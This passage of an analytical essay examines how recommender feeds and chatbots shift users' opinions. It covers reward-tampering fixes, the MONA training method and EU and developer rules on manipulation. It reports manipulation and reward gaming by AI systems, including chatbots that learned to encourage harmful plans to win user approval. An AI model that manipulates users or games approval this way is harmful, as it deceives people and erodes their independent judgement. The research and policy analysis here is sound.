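They also tried path-specific objectives there, using them to calculate the scores that decided which feeds to copy. All three ways of estimating users' opinions slowed the drift by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations cause some drift in this simulation, and accurate ones cause more because they repeat the same topics.

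As with myopic training, a company could undo the protection by keeping whichever feed got the most real clicks over several months. To prevent this, the company would also have to use the path-specific score when choosing between feeds, as in the simulation.

### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Several of these ideas come from research on reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by interfering with the mechanism that calculates it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a user is part of the environment that a feed acts on, not part of that mechanism, even though her clicks decide the score. The feed's reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and the feed changes the user rather than the rule. They call this "transition tampering", after the part of the model that describes what will happen next.

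The difference matters because, in the standard account of reward tampering, the system's actions don't change the intended goal. A designer who wants a robot to keep floors clean can still want that after the robot damages its sensors. A user's preferences are supposed to be the goal for a feed in the same way, but the feed can change them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also point out that three proposed fixes for reward tampering require "uninformativity". In a feed, this would mean a user's hidden preferences could not affect what the system observes next. But a recommender's records are mostly clicks, which depend on those preferences. If engineers removed the clicks from what the system observes, it could not learn which recommendations work.

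A fourth fix avoids this requirement by scoring the feed on clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that it might work in theory, but they ask how anyone could learn a detailed enough model and keep it up to date. If a user takes up politics for her own reasons and starts clicking on the few political items she sees, a feed that relies on her old preferences will keep showing her very few.

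The obvious answer is to update the model. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) does this with personal assistants that keep an explicit memory of a user's preferences and revise it when, say, her favourite drink changes. But the updated record includes any changes that the system itself caused, which was also the problem with relearning Bob's preferences every month. If the system's objective also counts rewards after the next update, it has an incentive to cause such changes.

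A policy baseline is a partial answer because it estimates how a user's preferences would have developed under a different feed. But it cannot predict, for example, that she will join a campaign in March, and once she has joined, someone has to decide whether the feed influenced her decision. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that research on reward tampering offers no "quick fix" for user tampering. That seems right, though their argument shows that the remaining fix is hard to build, not impossible.

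### Applying the idea to chatbots

Path-specific objectives seem to have remained a proposal with small simulated tests. A more recent method with a similar aim is *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains an agent to maximise only

immediate reward + an overseer's approval

at each step. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An agent can therefore learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. A chatbot that gradually made a user dependent on it over fifty conversations would get no credit for her later visits, unless the overseer approved of the steps that led there.

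*MONA* defends against plans that take many steps. It does not solve the problem of an agent getting an undeserved reward in a single step, which the paper describes as easier. For chatbots, this single-step problem may be more pressing. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to encourage harmful plans in conversations of only one or two exchanges. If an assistant's immediate reward is still a thumbs up from the user, *MONA* does not remove the incentive to win the user over before they give the rating.

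*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggested that someone other than the user could judge the chatbot's behaviour. The chatbot would then gain nothing merely by changing the user's mind, because her opinion would not affect the rating. But a reply that misleads her may also mislead the judge. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that training a system on human approval probably gives it an incentive to get that approval by any means.

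Uesato and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, cites among ways of removing incentives to deceive. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the agent takes one action and gets its reward for a different one. A chatbot might draft two replies, send one to the user and ask her to rate the other. The reply it sent could then no longer raise its own score by changing her mind. This protection works better for robots than for chatbots, because a person can judge a robot's plan before it has done anything to her, but she has to read a reply to rate it, and reading it can change her mind.

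Even a chatbot with no incentive to persuade may change what people think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) cites experiments in which language models influenced people's opinions while helping them write, search or make decisions, often without anyone intending it. The paper adds that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible. But chatbots also learn from what people write, so when people repeat an opinion that one version spread by accident, the next version can learn it, even if no version was rewarded for spreading it.

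## What do existing laws and developers' rules forbid?

Lawmakers and AI developers have already set limits on how software may influence people, although researchers have not agreed on a baseline or a threshold. These limits differ in what they protect, which methods they forbid, whether the influence must be intentional, how much harm it must do, and what would prove a breach.

None of these laws and rules deals well with a feed that changes opinions slowly, by accident and without deception. Suppose a large platform's feed, which we'll call the drifting feed, makes its users' political opinions 0.12 SD more conservative over two years. Turning on X's ranked feed produced a shift of that size in seven weeks. Every post in the drifting feed is genuine and none is false. Nobody at the company meant to change anyone's politics, and the feed would rank posts the same way if opinions never moved.

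### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, deals with manipulation. A company breaks it by selling, deploying or using an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
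- She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets these conditions, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Fines for violating the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the ban is so severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly.

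The European Commission interprets the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as including those a system has learned by itself, for instance because training on human feedback rewarded them. The chatbots of Williams and colleagues learned to encourage harmful plans in this way. In one of the Commission's own examples, a company builds a chatbot to keep people healthy, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result, the ban applies even though the company did not intend this.

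Manipulative behaviour is exempt if it is "merely incidental" and the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. This exception is close to the distinction between a side effect and a change that the system's objective rewards. The Commission also accepts that a system can have implicit objectives that nobody programmed. A feed that had learned to polarise people because polarised people click more might therefore count as using a manipulative technique. That would be harder to argue for the drifting feed, whose objective does not reward the change.

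The ban protects people's decisions and behaviour, and their opinions only indirectly. The Commission says that interfering with how people form opinions and beliefs can impair their decisions, but someone still has to act differently as a result. A changed vote might qualify, but a changed view of immigration would not if it never affected what the person did.

The harm must be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The ban therefore allows some manipulation. The European Commission describes a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and says the ban does not cover it because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits are large. If secretly steering people can wrong them even when it benefits them, this chatbot may wrong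 its users without breaking the law.

To prove a breach, an authority needs a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm, but it does not have to wait for the harm to happen. It normally considers how the system would affect an average member of the group. When manipulation is personalised, the authority can instead consider the effect on particular people, which would matter for a chatbot that singled out 2% of its users. Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count as such a situation, though exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

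The drifting feed almost certainly escapes the ban. One could argue that it is subliminal, because the Commission's description covers influence on people's values and opinions that they do not notice. One of its examples, "misdirection", involves drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. But most of the examples are things like images that flash by too fast to see, and users of the drifting feed see every post. The Commission also treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and follows users' preferences and controls. Even if the feed did use a forbidden technique, becoming slightly more conservative is not a significant harm. If the feed drew people towards violence, the harm would be clear, but an authority would still have to identify a forbidden technique.

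### What the Digital Services Act requires of feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms more directly. Article 25, in the text published by the Council of the EU, forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A violation requires neither intent nor harm, so in those respects the rule is much broader than the AI Act's ban. However, it does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

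Article 25 singles out three practices for possible guidelines: giving some choices more prominence, asking again after someone has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. All three concern buttons and menus. The DSA has separate articles on recommender systems, which suggests that its drafters did not expect Article 25 to govern ranking, though a lawyer could argue that the order of posts is also part of the interface. Even if Article 25 did govern ranking, the drifting feed would break it only if a gradual change of opinion counted as impairing people's decisions.

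Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main criteria that their recommenders use and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several versions of its feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling, which here means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

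These articles let users leave the drifting feed but do not forbid it. Leaving may not undo its effects, since turning off X's ranked feed changed none of the opinions that turning it on had changed. A feed without profiling may move opinions just as far if it shows everyone the most popular posts and those posts lean one way.

In March 2026, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes its option without profiling confusing and hard to reach, in breach of Articles 25, 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The EDPB (2025), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, had already advised platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling.

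Articles 34 and 35 come closest to covering the drifting feed. At least once a year, the largest platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including those from their recommenders. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as testing and changing the recommender. An effect can fall under these articles even if nobody intended it and every post was true.

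But somebody has to decide whether the effect is negative. The platform could argue that people often change their minds about politics and that a small shift to the right is no worse than a small shift to the left. The DSA sets no limit on how far opinions may move and no baseline for measuring the shift. It also requires the platform to consider how its countermeasures would affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

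Proving a breach would mean showing that the platform had assessed the risk carelessly or done too little about it. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how the recommender works and how the company tested it. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and under Article 40 approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. That could open some of the records that Russell said would settle whether feeds change people. But a platform that has never asked users about their opinions has no answers to hand over, and Article 34 does not explicitly require it to run a trial to get them.

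### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

In November 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. According to *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), an overview by the law firm William Fry, the act would forbid any business that deals with consumers from using an interface likely to manipulate them or otherwise "materially distort their economic behaviour". A companion proposal would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

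The word "economic" limits what this rule covers. It would ban fake warnings that only one room is left, because they change what people buy, but it would not cover the drifting feed, which changes what people think about politics. The proposal also covers personalisation, but the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes that part as aimed mainly at techniques that exploit people's vulnerabilities to influence what they buy.

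Another part of the proposal would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. This might weaken the drifting feed's influence by reducing how much of it people see. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats in the European Parliament want to go further and make non-personalised recommendations the default. That could matter a great deal, since many people never change a default. When the Commission published the proposal, neither the Parliament nor the member states had given their views, so the final law may be quite different.

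### What developers tell their chatbots

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Most of these rules are about chatbots, so the comparable hard case is a chatbot whose training data makes its answers slightly favor one side, and whose users gradually come to favor that side too.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 editions forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints over others. The assistant may write political arguments for a general audience, but not material designed to manipulate the views of particular people or demographic groups. The rule on emphasis could cover the leaning chatbot even if all its answers are true. It is less clear whether a lean the chatbot picked up from its data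 counts as an agenda.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, encourage independent thinking, and be wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in the same direction could affect society far more than one person doing so.

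That reasoning applies to the chatbot whose answers lean one way, even if no single answer misleads anyone. But an instruction can correct a lean only if the model can detect it. The disclosure test has the same weakness, because a model can't apply it to an influence it hasn't detected.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out when a model's abilities become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The September 2025 edition added harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, probably causing harm on a severe scale. The threshold concerns how people could misuse a model, rather than how the model ordinarily treats its users. The leaning chatbot would fall far below it unless its influence led to something like mass violence.

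None of these documents gives users a right to complain to a regulator, and the companies can rewrite them. It is also hard to check whether a model follows them. An outsider can ask a chatbot matching questions from the left and the right and compare the answers, but the chatbots that Williams and colleagues studied passed standard tests while treating a small group of users badly. The developer would have to follow real users over time to find out whether their views were drifting.

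### Designing feeds around long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms publish which factors their recommenders use, how much weight each factor gets, and how the platforms measure success. Users should be able to choose feeds based on what they say they want, and minors should by default get a feed designed for long-term value instead of immediate engagement. Platforms should also run long-term holdout experiments, in which a random group of users goes without design changes for a year or more, and publish the overall results.

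A holdout could easily detect a drift of 0.12 SD. If the platform surveyed 20,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.01 SD, a twelfth of the drift. But the platform would have to ask about political opinions, not only whether people found their time on the feed worthwhile. The holdout group would also still have the old version of the feed, so if that version moved opinions by the same amount, the two groups would not differ.

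Designing for long-term value would not necessarily stop the drift in users' opinions either, because users may be happy with the feed that changed their views and say so in surveys. Ranking posts by what users say they want can even make a feed more one-sided, as Milli and colleagues found with tweets. These recommendations would still help with a feed that keeps people scrolling through things they would rather not see, which may be the more common problem.

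### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it protects | What it forbids or requires | Intent needed? | Harm needed? | What would show a breach | Does it reach slow, honest, accidental drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Decisions and behaviour | Forbids subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | No, but there is an exception for incidental manipulation | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | A plausible link from technique to decision to harm | Almost certainly not |
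| DSA, Article 25 | Free and informed decisions | Forbids deceptive or manipulative interfaces | No | No | The design of the interface | Probably not |
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | Choice between feeds | Require disclosure and an option without profiling | No | No | Missing information, or an option that is missing or hard to find | Only by giving users a way out |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Public debate, elections, health and rights | Require platforms to assess and reduce risks | No | A negative effect, actual or foreseeable | A careless assessment or weak countermeasures | Yes, if the drift counts as negative |
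| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Consumers' economic behaviour | Would forbid manipulative interfaces | No | Likely manipulation or distortion | The design of the interface | No |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) | Users' own judgement | Forbids steering and targeted political manipulation | Unclear, since it refers to an agenda | No | Tests of the model's answers | Perhaps, in a chatbot |
| Anthropic's constitution (2026) | Beliefs and independent thinking | Forbids illegitimate influence and asks for balance | Not for balance | No | Tests of the model's answers | Yes, in a chatbot that can notice its lean |
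| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Requires safeguards above a threshold | No | Severe | Tests of the model's abilities | No |

Few of these rules require proof of intent, so it matters less than one might expect that the feed's drift is accidental. The stricter laws don't cover the feed because they require either a bad method or a serious harm, and it involves neither. The DSA's rules on systemic risk don't require a bad method, but they leave the platform a lot of room to decide what counts as a problem and what to do about it.

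### Would a ban on changing opinions restrict free expression?

Forbidding feeds to change people's political opinions at all would close this gap, but it would conflict with free expression, much of which is meant to change opinions. Suppose a newspaper proves that a minister took bribes, and a feed shows the story to millions of people. If the story turns 5% of them against the minister, the feed has broken the law. Because the law would penalise feeds only for showing speech that persuaded people, platforms would have good reason to hide whatever was most likely to change minds.

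Enforcing it would also require the state to track what people think and to decide which changes in their views a feed had caused. Few people would trust a government with that power just before an election.

The order of posts may itself be a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as it protects a newspaper editor. The Court did not decide whether this protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own, and the drifting feed may be one of these. Even if its ranking expresses nothing, the people who write the posts are still speaking, and its users have an interest in being able to read them.

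The usual reply is that a law can restrict methods without restricting opinions. Laws against fraud forbid lying to get someone's money, whatever the lie is about. Similarly, the AI Act's ban applies equally to subliminal messages for left-wing and right-wing parties, and both parties can still use evidence, argument and emotion. This reply works well as long as the forbidden methods are clear. But "manipulative" is less clear than "false", and officials may be quicker to see manipulation in views they dislike. That is a good reason to interpret the ban narrowly and to require serious harm.

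The reply does not help with the drifting feed, which uses no method that such a law could forbid. Duties to disclose how a feed works, measure its effects and offer an alternative restrict expression much less than a ban does, and they can apply whichever way opinions move. A duty to reduce "negative effects" on public debate is harder to enforce impartially. If one platform drifts to the right and another drifts equally far to the left, a regulator who acts against only one of them may be judging the opinions rather than the influence. Treating equal drifts alike would avoid that bias, but a feed that changed people's views by correcting a false rumour would then face the same demands as one that changed them by repeating it.
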